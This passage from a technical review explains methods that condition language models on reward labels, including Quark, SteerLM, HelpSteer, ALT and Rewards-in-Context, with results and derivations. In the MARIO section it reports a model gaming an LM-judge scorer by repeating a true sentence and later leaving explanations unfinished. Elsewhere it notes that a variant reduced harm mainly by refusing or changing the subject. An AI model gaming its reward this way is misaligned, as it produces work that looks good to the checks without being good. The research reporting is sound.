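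Quark also changed the sentiment of continuations. After negative prompts, almost none of GPT-2's continuations were positive, compared with 43 per cent with PPO and 47 per cent with Quark. When trained towards negative sentiment instead, Quark reduced the share of positive continuations after positive prompts from 99 to 28 per cent. To reduce repetition, Quark was applied to a smaller GPT-2 with eight quantiles, and it raised a diversity score from 0.04 to 0.35. Unlikelihood training, which penalises repeated words, reached 0.61, and the two methods together reached 0.67.

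### What each part of the method contributes

Lu and colleagues changed one part of the toxicity setup at a time and tested the results on a separate set of prompts. The table shows the effects of changing where the new responses came from and which quantiles the model trained on.

| Source of new responses | Quantiles used in training | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 |
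| Random tokens | All | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| Original model | All | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| Top token | Best only | 0.115 | 21.92 |
| Trained model, no tokens | Best only | 0.263 | 14.19 |

When the original model writes all the responses, the pool grows but its mix of rewards does not improve. The model being trained only learns to reproduce the best fifth of what GPT-2 would have written, which is close to plain reward conditioning on a fixed dataset. This setup scored 0.291, while GPT-2 itself scored 0.527 on the test prompts, so labels alone seem to provide most of the reduction and repeated sampling the rest. This split is rough because the two figures come from different sets of prompts.

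Sampling with random tokens gave 0.286, hardly better than using the original model. The model then writes as many responses for the bottom token as for the top one, so the pool's best responses improve slowly. The loop helps mainly because each round starts from the best the model can do so far. Sampling with only the top token adds few new examples for the middle of the scale, which is a drawback for someone who wants intermediate levels. Sampling with all the tokens would supply more of these examples, but Lu and colleagues report only how it affected results for the top token.

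Training on the best quantile alone reduced toxicity from 0.194 to 0.115, so the model can learn to avoid toxic text without bad examples. But it seems to need them to write well, since without them bigram diversity fell from 0.79 to 0.43 and perplexity rose by more than 70 per cent. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the few responses it saw. The lower quantiles add four times as much text, on many subjects, and the reward tokens let the model learn from it without copying its toxicity when given the top token.

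Removing the tokens while still training on the best quantile gave 0.263. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the tokens matter. But the comparison with 0.115 is puzzling, because a token that appears before every training example gives the model no information about reward. Some other difference between the two runs may explain the gap.

At this weight, the KL penalty did far less to keep the text fluent than training on all the quantiles did. Removing the penalty raised perplexity from 12.72 to 13.29 and lowered toxicity from 0.194 to 0.192. An approximation that needs less computation, because it uses only the token the model wrote, gave a perplexity of 13.86, worse than no penalty. Higher weights produced more fluent text with slightly more toxicity.

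Using more quantiles lowered toxicity but made the text slightly less fluent. With more quantiles, the top token covers a narrower group of responses with a higher average reward, which moves the model further from its original behaviour. In the first round of the toy example, that average is 0.67 with two quantiles, 0.80 with five and 0.85 with ten. More quantiles should also make intermediate commands more precise, since each token covers a smaller range of rewards, but each token also has fewer examples. Lu and colleagues tried between two and ten quantiles and chose the number based on how well the top token worked.

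Sampling more often during the same 8,000 steps also reduced toxicity and made the text more varied. The pool then contains more good responses, so the model trains on each one less often.

### Tokens with fixed meanings, and several rewards at once

When the reward can take only a few values, Quark can give each value its own token, which then means the same thing in every round. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023), which trained a model to explain its answers to questions, used Quark this way, with three reward groups labelled 1, 0 and −1. With one group per value, the groups are no longer equal in size, and a rare value may have too few examples for the model to learn from.

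Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, extended Quark to several rewards. Their method, MARIO, aims to get a small model, with 0.7 billion parameters, to explain its answers. It scores each explanation for plausibility, for lack of repetition, and for how much it helps another model predict the correct answer. A fourth reward is 1 if the small model's own answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each reward has its own set of tokens, five for each of the first three rewards and two for the last, and the input includes one token from each set.

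One version of MARIO uses all four sets of tokens from the start, while another introduces them one at a time. The four rewards' tokens can appear in the input in 24 possible orders, too many to test, so Ramnath and colleagues tried only two, from the model's strongest property to its weakest and the reverse.

Using a separate token for each reward distinguishes an explanation that is mediocre in every way from one that is plausible but repetitive. If the rewards were multiplied together and ordinary Quark were run on the product, both explanations could get the same token. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, MARIO answered 65.1 per cent correctly, compared with 62.0 for the product method, 61.6 for filtering out explanations that led to wrong answers, and 57.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. MARIO had the best average across the four measures on all five sets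 of questions, although on one set it beat filtering by only 68.6 to 68.5.

The tokens allow 250 combinations, so a user could in principle ask for high plausibility and moderate repetition. But Ramnath and colleagues used the tokens to get the best explanations on every measure. Many other combinations would have few examples in the pool, and some might have none.

Their description also differs from Lu's in a way that matters for intermediate levels. In theirs, the program sorts each new batch separately and attaches the tokens before adding the batch to the pool. In the toy example, the responses with rewards of 0.45 and 0.50 would get token 3 in the first batch, and those with 0.78 and 0.80 would get it in the second. Given token 3, a model that learned this perfectly would produce responses from both reward ranges but none in between. Sorting the whole pool again avoids this problem.

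Neither method corrects for a poor scorer. Ramnath and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy by asking another language model whether an explanation was correct. Quark then produced explanations such as "The snow leopard is a cat" written twice, because repeating a true statement was an easy way to score well. After the researchers added a reward for varied wording, the model began to leave its explanations unfinished.

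### Advantage labels for robots

Developers have since applied similar labels to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They labeled each part of an attempt by adding the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input.

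The advantage is the difference between what happened and what a second network predicted. This network estimates from the scene how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. Suppose it estimates 100 steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 30. The robot is now on course to finish in 80 steps instead of 100, so its actions had an advantage of 20. Actions get the positive label if their advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, so good movements can get it even in an attempt that later failed.

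The training loop resembles Quark's. The robot attempts the task, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and the second network trains on all the attempts so far. The program then updates the labels, and the robot's model trains on everything again. As the attempts improve, the second network predicts better results, so movements that once exceeded its predictions can lose their positive label. People sometimes take over to correct a mistake, and their corrections always get a positive label.

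During training, the program leaves out some labels at random, so the model also learns to act without one. This makes it possible to exaggerate the difference between labelled and unlabelled behaviour when the robot runs. Amin and colleagues found that strong exaggeration can cause aggressive movements and preferred to make the label stricter by adjusting the threshold. *DistAL* (2026), which reuses the two labels, sets the threshold so that 30 per cent of labels are positive.

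Training on the robot's own attempts and human corrections more than doubled successes per hour on the espresso and varied laundry tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds without human corrections raised successes per hour by 50 per cent. On the same data, PPO and advantage-weighted regression, which makes little use of the poor attempts, both achieved far fewer successes per hour.

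With only two labels, though, the user cannot ask for moderately good folding. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed labels. Its prompts give the length of the attempt to the nearest 500 steps, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. People rate the quality and mark the mistakes. A label of 2,000 steps means the same length in every round, whereas the reward that a Quark token stands for depends on the rest of the pool.

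Ai and colleagues tested whether the labels help a model learn from data of uneven quality. They trained laundry-folding models on the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the human demonstrations, or on all of them. As they added worse demonstrations, performance kept improving with the labels but could fall without them. The single π0.7 model also matched versions of π\*0.6 that had been trained separately for each task, partly because it learned from those versions' recorded attempts.

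When the robot runs, Ai and colleagues always command a quality of 5 and no mistakes. They set the length so that only 15 per cent of the recorded attempts at the task were shorter. Their results therefore show that the labels help the robot perform well, but not whether a command of 3 produces work that a person would rate 3. π0.7 is still the latest model that its developer, Physical Intelligence, lists by name, although the company began offering newer models to customers in October 2026.

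On robots, conditioning on quality labels does not always beat simpler methods. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) compared conditioning on the highest of five quality labels with filtering and weighting the data, using three robot models. Conditioning improved average success over ordinary imitation by a relative 74 per cent on one model, 8 per cent on a second and 1 per cent on a third. On the second model, filtering did better than conditioning in all four settings tested.

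## How does SteerLM train on attribute scores?

SteerLM, a fine-tuning method from NVIDIA, puts scores for several named attributes, such as quality, humour and toxicity, in front of each response. People rate each response by itself on a fixed scale, so a humour score of 6 means the same thing throughout training. A Quark token instead gives a response's rank on one reward, which can change as the pool of responses grows. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents the method as an easier alternative to reinforcement learning that also lets users adjust the attributes after training.

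### The four steps

Dong and colleagues started with Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers had rated the responses on 13 attributes. They kept seven: quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humour and inappropriateness. They left out others, such as hate speech, because users would always want those at zero. They converted the ratings, which ran from 0 to 1, to whole numbers from 0 to 9.

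They first train a scorer. This is a language model that reads a prompt x and a response y and writes the label v as text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". It predicts each token of the label from the prompt, the response and the part of the label it has already written, so training minimises

−Σ log P(vₜ | x, y, v₍<t₎)

The scorer then labels the training data. Its scores replace the volunteers' ratings, which evens out differences between strict and generous raters. It also labels 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, a collection by the AI company Anthropic that has no attribute ratings. For each attribute, it assigns the most probable score. For example, if it gives a probability of 0.4 to a score of 9 and 0.3 each to 4 and 5, it assigns 9, although the probability-weighted average is 6.3.

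In the third step, a second model learns to write the response from the prompt and the label, minimising

−Σ log P(yₜ | v, x, y₍<t₎)

Poor responses stay in the data with their low scores, as in other kinds of reward conditioning.

In the last step, the model generates new training data. A program lists every combination of scores in the training data, keeps those with a quality of 9, and picks among them at random to use as commands. The model writes several responses to each prompt under these commands. The scorer rates the responses, and the model trains on them with the scores they achieved. A response that scores 6 for quality when the command was 9 therefore becomes an example of quality 6. The commands can include middle values for humour and the other attributes, but quality is always 9, so the model never generates responses to a command for a quality of 5 in this step.

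### What a command looks like

The scorer reads the prompt and the response and then writes the label. The second model reads the prompt and the label and then writes the response. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, a tutorial for a later version with nine attributes and scores from 0 to 4, shows the whole input. It begins with a system message about a curious user and a helpful assistant. Next come a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and a marker that opens the label. If the question is "What is gravity?", a teacher who wants a short, simple and slightly funny answer could end the input with this label:

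`quality:4,toxicity:0,humor:1,creativity:0,helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:1,verbosity:1`

The model's response starts on the next line. In the original format, each response in a conversation has its own label, so a user could ask for more humour halfway through.

The tutorial's example asks for a poem about NVIDIA in the style of Shakespeare, with toxicity, humour and creativity set to 0 and every other attribute set to 4. The model wrote four rhyming stanzas. Nobody scored the poem's creativity, and it is unclear what a creativity of 0 would mean when the request is for a poem.

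### Results at the top, and a few middle settings

Dong and colleagues trained two models, one with 43 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. For the main test, they set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other attributes to 0. GPT-4 scored these models' and ChatGPT-3.5's responses to 80 prompts. The larger model's total was 104.2 per cent of ChatGPT's, compared with 94.2 per cent for an Open Assistant model trained by reinforcement learning. The Open Assistant model was built on a smaller base, though, and its responses were shorter; GPT-4 tends to score longer ones higher. Twelve volunteers also ranked SteerLM above ChatGPT-3.5, but the confidence intervals of the two ratings overlapped.

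An experiment with one base model gives clearer evidence that labels help. The model reached 79.7 per cent of ChatGPT's total when trained on all the Open Assistant conversations without labels, and 96.2 per cent when the human ratings were added as labels. Extra training on the 3,400 best responses raised this to 98.1 per cent, and using the scorer's labels raised it to 102.7 per cent. Finally, the sampling step added only 0.5 points.

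Middle values appear only in two small demonstrations. In the first, Dong and colleagues took 100 conversation openings that people had written to provoke harmful responses, and set toxicity to 0, 3, 6 and 9. The responses' average Perspective API scores were 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. The scores rose with each setting, but more than half of the increase came between 0 and 3, and the average was low even at 9. Perspective's scale differs from the one used in training, so these figures don't give a calibration error. SteerLM's own scorer could have rated the responses on the training scale, but Dong and colleagues don't report such ratings.

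In the second demonstration, the model was asked for a joke and told one with humour set to 9, but said it didn't know any at 6 or lower. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it gave a plain list of activities at settings from 0 to 3, added a playful remark at 6, and gave a romantic line at 9. A setting of 6 therefore produced some humour for the second prompt but none for the first.

### The HelpSteer ratings

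Creativity and humour have little to do with an answer's usefulness, and models trained on Open Assistant did poorly on tasks such as summarising a document. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of the qualities they expected to matter more. NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each of 10,459 prompts, and about 200 people in the United States rated them. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained. The table paraphrases the instructions to the raters.

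| Attribute | Score of 0 | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Helps in part | Does all that the user wanted | 2.79 |
| Correctness | Entirely wrong | Mixes right and wrong | Correct and complete | 2.84 |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | A little unclear | Clear throughout | 3.30 |
| Complexity | Children can understand it | Suits a high-school graduate | Reads like an expert's work | 1.44 |
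| Verbosity | As short as possible | Average length for the request | Very long or detailed | 1.53 |

Few people would ask for half-correct answers, but many would want a complexity or verbosity of 2, so precise control of the middle of the scale would be useful for those two attributes.

Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer responses only to train the scorer, now a 13-billion-parameter model that outputs a number for each of nine attributes. They used the scorer to label the Open Assistant conversations, then trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on the labelled conversations for nearly two passes. They dropped the sampling step because it had brought little improvement.

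At test time, the researchers set creativity, humour and toxicity to 0 and everything else to 4. A complexity of 4 is more than three standard deviations above the HelpSteer average, so the raters had seen few responses that complex. The main test was MT Bench, which has 80 questions with follow-ups and uses GPT-4 to score the answers from 1 to 10. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions.

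| Model | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,536 |
| Same conversations without labels | 6.29 | 0.493 | 1,024 |
| PPO on HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 0.504 | 7,168 |
| Direct preference optimisation on HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 0.502 | 2,048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 6.86 | 0.528 | Not published |

Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Meta trained its own version of the model, Llama 2 70B Chat, by reinforcement learning. In a blind test, volunteers preferred SteerLM to the PPO model in 62.9 per cent of comparisons and to Meta's version in 57.5 per cent.

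SteerLM and the PPO model differed in both training method and data, because only SteerLM had the new HelpSteer ratings. When Wang and colleagues removed the five HelpSteer attributes from the labels, SteerLM's MT Bench score fell to 6.9, below PPO's. Much of SteerLM's lead therefore seems to come from better ratings. Its lower resource use is easier to credit to the method.

Wang and colleagues also varied complexity and verbosity separately. Raising verbosity increased the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising complexity increased the reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1, although the complexity scale is supposed to run from children's language to an expert's. The reading-level formula uses only word and sentence length, so it may miss technical content. They published results only for the lowest and highest settings, so the effect of the settings in between is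 unclear.

### SteerLM 2.0

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *HelpSteer2* that the original SteerLM method does not explicitly make responses follow the commanded attributes. Fine-tuning makes existing responses more probable after their labels, but it does not test what the model writes when a user supplies the label. SteerLM 2.0 adds a stage that compares the model's own responses with a mathematical target.

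The target follows from two ways of writing the probability that a prompt x leads to response y with attribute scores a:

P(a|x,y) · P(y|x) = P(y|a,x) · P(a|x)

Dividing both sides by P(a|x) gives

P(y|a,x) = P(a|x,y) · P(y|x) / P(a|x)

The denominator is the sum of P(a|x,y) · P(y|x) over all possible responses. It is the same for every response, so

P(y|a,x) ∝ P(a|x,y) · P(y|x)

The conditional distribution P(y|x,a) is what ideal reward conditioning would learn, with several scores a in place of one reward. An ordinary fine-tuned model supplies P(y|x), and the scorer supplies P(a|x,y).

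The scorer outputs a single number for each attribute, but the formula needs a probability for every score. Wang and colleagues rescale the number to a value r between 0 and 1, then use a Beta distribution with parameters 24r and 24(1 − r), which has an average of r. The probability of each score is the area under its part of the distribution's curve. They chose 24 to match the training data. For a rating of 2 out of 4, the distribution has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so most of the probability goes to 2 and a little to 1 and 3.

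Nobody can sample from the target directly, because the scorer rates only finished responses. The original SteerLM model, Q′, therefore writes ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts with the command in the input. Each response gets the weight

w = P(a|x,y) · P(y|x) / Q′(y|a,x)

The division corrects for how often Q′ writes each response. Dividing the ten weights by their sum turns them into target shares, w′. The model in training, Q, starts as a copy of Q′ and has its own shares, b′, which come from normalising Q(y|a,x) / Q′(y|a,x) in the same way. Training minimises the KL divergence between the two sets of shares:

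Σ w′ · log(w′ / b′)

This raises the probability of a response if its target share is larger than its current share and lowers it if the target share is smaller. The following made-up example has three responses instead of ten.

| Response | P(a\|x,y) | P(y\|x) / Q′(y\|a,x) | Weight w | Target share w′ | Starting share b′ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.33 | +0.10 |
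| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.33 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

Response A is twice as likely as response B to have the commanded scores, but Q′ already gives A a higher probability than the ordinary model does, so training pushes both responses equally. The divergence starts at 0.09 and would reach zero if the shares matched.

Each response's weight is relative to the other responses sampled from Q′. If none of the ten has the commanded scores, the weights still add up to one, and the closest responses get the most weight. The method can therefore train the model to hit a level more reliably if it already hits that level sometimes, but it can do little for a level the model never reaches. Wang and colleagues ran the procedure twice, using the improved model to generate the responses for the second round.

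The procedure should in theory cover many combinations of scores, but training used only one: 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. The middle value of 2 became the default for complexity and verbosity because it gave better answers than the earlier 4. It did so because responses in the new HelpSteer2 data were about three times as long as those in HelpSteer.

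The table shows results for models built on Llama 3 70B. A newer version of GPT-4 scored the MT Bench answers, so those scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. AlpacaEval and Arena Hard also test helpfulness.

| Model | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without labels | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
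| SteerLM 2.0, first round | 8.24 | 0.591 | 31.1 | 38.8 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

The MT Bench score rose by 0.11 points over two rounds, while the other scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues also used MT Bench to choose which saved versions of their models to keep.

None of these benchmarks measures whether responses had the requested attribute scores, such as a complexity of 2 or a helpfulness of 4. The paper reports no measure of this match, although the new stage was meant to improve it. The data for such a test may have existed already. Wang and colleagues had generated some of the HelpSteer2 responses with randomly chosen SteerLM labels to add variety, and people then rated the responses on the same attributes. Comparing the labels with the ratings would have given the calibration error of those earlier models.

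Such a test would have needed several raters per response. After filtering, agreement among the HelpSteer2 raters was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for complexity and 0.55 for verbosity, where 1 means perfect agreement. Complexity and verbosity, the two attributes for which people most often want a middle value, are therefore among the harder ones for raters to agree on.

### Phrases instead of numbers

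A label can also be a phrase. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) kept Quark's training loop but replaced its five tokens with "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". Perspective API had changed since Quark's publication, so they rescored Quark's responses. Average maximum toxicity was 0.148 for Quark and 0.082 for their method, ALT, and the text was about as fluent. ALT's reported lead over PPO is less certain because they used PPO's old score.

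The five phrases carry no more information about a response than the five tokens did, but the model already knows from pretraining what "slightly toxic" means and that it falls between "nontoxic" and "toxic". It has to learn the meaning of a new token from scratch. This difference probably explains why the model learns faster with the phrases.

For summaries of Reddit posts, the labels ran from "Excellent" to "Horrible". On this task, Abadal Lloret and colleagues ranked the responses to each post separately, which they found crucial for training. The labels were relative to the post, so a "Mediocre" summary of an easy post could be better than an "Excellent" summary of a hard one. GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's half the time, and Quark's to PPO's 36 per cent of the time.

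The ALT paper also compared phrases with SteerLM-style numbers. GPT-3.5 sorted responses to users' questions into four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". ALT used these phrases as labels, while the paper's version of SteerLM converted each one to fixed scores, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2" for the best category. With ALT, the share of responses in the best category rose by 49 per cent and the share of harmful ones fell by half. The SteerLM version became less harmful mainly by refusing to answer or changing the subject. Its perplexity also rose very high, meaning its text had moved far from what the original model would write.

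This result is weak evidence about SteerLM as NVIDIA trained it. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned once on a large set of existing responses and sampled new ones at most once, whereas Abadal Lloret and colleagues ran 20 rounds of sampling and training on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, without a KL penalty. In HelpSteer, SteerLM's responses had the lowest perplexity of all the models compared, although perplexity was measured with a different model there. The experiment does suggest that, when sampling and training are repeated in this way, a model can learn from judgements given as phrases but fail to learn from the same judgements given as numbers, though Abadal Lloret and colleagues do not explain why.

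Training on free-form comments worked worse than training on fixed phrases. When GPT-3.5 wrote a short comment on each summary, the model trained on those comments did not improve on the starting model. The comments sometimes contradicted each other about the same summary.

### Whole critiques as commands

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) later had more success with free comments. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, they argue that a single number loses too much information. For example, a correct but repetitive response and a concise one full of typos might both get 0.8. They instead put a full critique before the question and train the model, which they call a feedback-conditional policy, to write a response that would receive that critique. The target is again a response's ordinary probability multiplied by the probability of its label, which is now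 the critique.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using critiques by GPT-5-nano. The model first learned from one correct and one incorrect response per problem. It then generated responses conditioned on favourable critiques, received new critiques of them, and trained on the results. Its average accuracy on five tests rose from 27.0 per cent before training to 38.7 per cent. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, reached 38.4 per cent.

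Luo and colleagues also tested commands that were less than fully favourable. The table shows results on 500 mathematics problems, of which the untrained model answered 63.8 per cent correctly.

| Critique in the input | Accuracy | Responses with code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct but slightly verbose, with unnecessary code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |
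| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |

The model responds to the critiques but doesn't follow them exactly. The two middle critiques describe correct answers, so accuracy should have stayed near 68.5 per cent. Instead it fell by 7 and 15 points, a side effect of asking for longer text or code. The model may have learned to associate any complaint with wrong answers. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of a related problem, in which models trained on whole critiques may follow them even when the critiques are wrong.

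Feedback in words distinguishes faults that a single number would combine, and it lets the model use what it learned in pretraining. SteerLM's list of scores also distinguishes some faults, but only through attributes that someone chose in advance.

Words are harder to use as a scale. "Excellent" ranks above "Good", but there is no agreed distance between them and no standard way to ask for something a quarter of the way along. Calibration error can't be measured until somebody decides which score each phrase stands for. In ALT's toxicity experiment, the phrases stood for ranks in a pool that became milder over time, so "toxic" could end up labelling text that few readers would call toxic. Numbers in the prompt, which Rewards-in-Context also uses for several rewards at once, at least specify a level that a scorer can check.

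Repeated training can also make a model take a verbal command to an extreme. When Luo and colleagues included critiques that praised conciseness, the model wrote shorter responses, received more praise for being concise, and trained on those responses. Because the praise set no target length, the responses kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so the researchers removed the critiques about length.

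## How do models learn from rewards written as numbers in the prompt?

Developers can write the reward as an ordinary number without adding tokens or defining a fixed set of levels. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried the simplest version, with one reward, in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* and called it conditional alignment.

### One number before the response

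Hu and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on about 100,000 instructions and responses. They trained a reward model on human comparisons and used it to score roughly 100,000 responses. These varied in quality because some came from the fine-tuning data and others from the comparison data, which pairs better responses with worse ones.

Hu and colleagues normalised the reward model's raw scores, which had no fixed range, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. A reward of 0 then means an average response for that dataset, and 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above average. They wrote this number to one decimal place between the instruction and the response, then trained the language model to produce the response.

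In the tests, the commanded reward was always 5.0. Most training responses had rewards between −2.5 and 2.5, so the model was told to write something better than nearly all the text it had learned from.

One experiment compared conditional alignment with three other methods. The first, filtering, trained only on responses with a reward above 0, roughly the better half. The second, reward-weighted regression, weighted each response by exp(reward/5). The third was PPO with the same reward model. GPT-4 rated the answers to 160 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

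| Method | Vicuna prompts | MT Bench prompts | Average | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | Not given |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional alignment | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |

Conditional alignment and PPO scored about the same, differing by 0.04 points on average, and each won on one set of prompts. GPT-4 read all five answers to a question together, and the published template puts conditional alignment's answer first, which may have helped it. People who ranked the answers also found the two methods about equal, but they judged only detail, clarity and friendliness, not whether the answers were true.

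The lead over filtering and weighting is larger, even though those methods used the same scored responses. The weighting was mild. With a divisor of 5, a response with a reward of 2.5 counts only 2.7 times as much as one with a reward of −2.5, so the model still learned a lot from the bad responses. That may be why the weighted model ended up worse than the model with no further training. Conditional alignment, like Quark, labels the bad responses instead of giving them less weight.

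Conditional alignment took 9 per cent of PPO's computing time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they had not fully optimised their PPO system, so the real difference in computing time is probably smaller.

### Several numbers at once

One number cannot express a conflict between two goals, and the most helpful answer to a dangerous question may also be the most harmful. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore put several rewards in the prompt. They score each training response with several reward models, normalise each reward as Hu and colleagues did, and write the values to one decimal place after the prompt, each with a marker identifying the reward. A response might have the label "harmless 1.2, helpful −0.4". Training uses the same objective as SteerLM, with reward-model scores in place of whole-number attribute ratings. Yang and colleagues suspect that SteerLM's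 small set of values makes it harder for a model to extrapolate to higher rewards, but they did not test this.

They call this first stage offline training because it uses existing responses only. It leaves a gap in the data. Most responses in the collection have middling rewards, and few lie near the Pareto frontier, which is the set of results where no reward can rise without another falling. An online stage fills the gap with responses from the model itself:

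1. A program picks 20,000 training prompts at random. For each prompt it commands the maximum of every reward except one, and a random value of the remaining one.
2. The model responds, and the reward models score the responses. The new labels state the rewards that the responses achieved, not the ones commanded.
3. The program drops every response that is at or below the 0.7 quantile on all the rewards. The 0.7 quantile is the value that 70 per cent of responses do not exceed.
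4. The model trains for another 4,000 steps on the remaining responses, together with some from the original data that passed the same filter.

The filter keeps a response if it beats 70 per cent of the others on at least one reward. It therefore keeps a flat refusal that ranks in the top 5 per cent for harmlessness and the bottom 5 per cent for helpfulness, but removes a response that beats 60 per cent of the others on both. If the two rewards were independent, the filter would remove 49 per cent of responses. If they conflict, it removes fewer, but at least 40 per cent.

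The filter removes the examples a model needs for learning to produce moderate amounts of both rewards, whereas Quark keeps training on its lower quantiles. Yang and colleagues found that most of the online stage's benefit came from training on new responses and that the filter added only a little. Someone who cares about the middle of the scale could therefore leave the filter out without losing much.

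### From preferences to commanded rewards

Yang and colleagues assume that users think in preferences, such as "harmlessness matters four times as much as helpfulness". They represent these as weights that add up to one, in this case 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness. Because the model was trained on rewards, the weights must be converted into rewards.

Let zᵢ be the position of a commanded reward within its range, from 0 for the minimum to 1 for the maximum. The commanded reward is then

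Rᵢ = minimumᵢ + zᵢ · (maximumᵢ − minimumᵢ)

The obvious rule sets zᵢ equal to the weight wᵢ. Yang and colleagues call this the linear rule and found that it did worse than rules they derived from an optimisation problem. The problem is to choose the positions that maximise the weighted total

Σ wᵢzᵢ, subject to (Σ zᵢᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 1

The constraint is a simple model of the conflict between the rewards. It rules out having every reward at its maximum at once. The number p is greater than 1, and a higher p makes the conflict less severe, allowing more of both rewards together.

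The solution takes a few lines. Since a larger z always increases the total, the best choice uses up the whole constraint, so the zᵢᵖ add up to exactly 1. With a multiplier u for the constraint, differentiating Σ wᵢzᵢ − u(Σ zᵢᵖ − 1) with respect to zᵢ and setting the result to zero gives

wᵢ = u · p · zᵢᵖ⁻¹

Each zᵢ is therefore proportional to wᵢ^(1/(p−1)). Scaling the positions so that their p-th powers add up to 1 gives

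zᵢ = wᵢ^(1/(p−1)) / (Σⱼ wⱼ^(p/(p−1)))^(1/p)

For p = 2, each position is the weight divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the square root of 0.64 + 0.04 is about 0.825, so the positions are about 0.97 and 0.24.

As p goes to infinity, the constraint weakens to a cap of 1 on each position. The best choice is then the maximum of every reward, whatever the weights, so the user's preference has no effect. Yang and colleagues fix this with a hand-designed rule. With N rewards, any weight of at least 1/N gets the maximum, and a smaller weight w gets the position N·w. For two rewards, a weight of 0.8 gives 1 and a weight of 0.2 gives 0.4. They used this rule, which they label p = ∞, in their main experiments because it is simple.

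The table adds the numbers that would appear in the prompt, on a scale from −4 to 4. Yang and colleagues used about the same range after replacing the dataset's extreme values so that a few outliers would not stretch the scale.

| Rule | Positions for weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Rewards in the prompt | Positions for weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Rewards in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80%, 20% | 2.4, −2.4 | 50%, 50% | 0.0, 0.0 |
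| p = 2 | 97%, 24% | 3.8, −2.1 | 71%, 71% | 1.7, 1.7 |
| p = ∞ | 100%, 40% | 4.0, −0.8 | 100%, 100% | 4.0, 4.0 |

The last two columns show the flaw in the linear rule most clearly. For a user who cares equally about both rewards, the rule sets both commands to 0.0, the level of an average training response. The linear positions always add up to 100 per cent, as if raising one reward by some share of its range always lowered the other by the same share of its own range. A model that can do better still receives a command for the worse combination. If the achieved rewards matched the commands exactly, the weighted total for weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would be 0.68 under the linear rule, 0.82 with p = 2 and 0.88 with p = ∞.

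In the experiments, p = 2 and p = ∞ produced very similar frontiers, both better than the linear one. The similarity is odd because, for equal weights, one rule commands 1.7 for both rewards and the other commands 4.0. The derivation assumes that achieved rewards rise in proportion to commanded ones, and a model that fitted this assumption would have given clearly different results for the two rules. Hardly any response can be four standard deviations above average on two conflicting rewards, so the higher command may have been unable to raise the achieved rewards any further.

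### What a middle value means here

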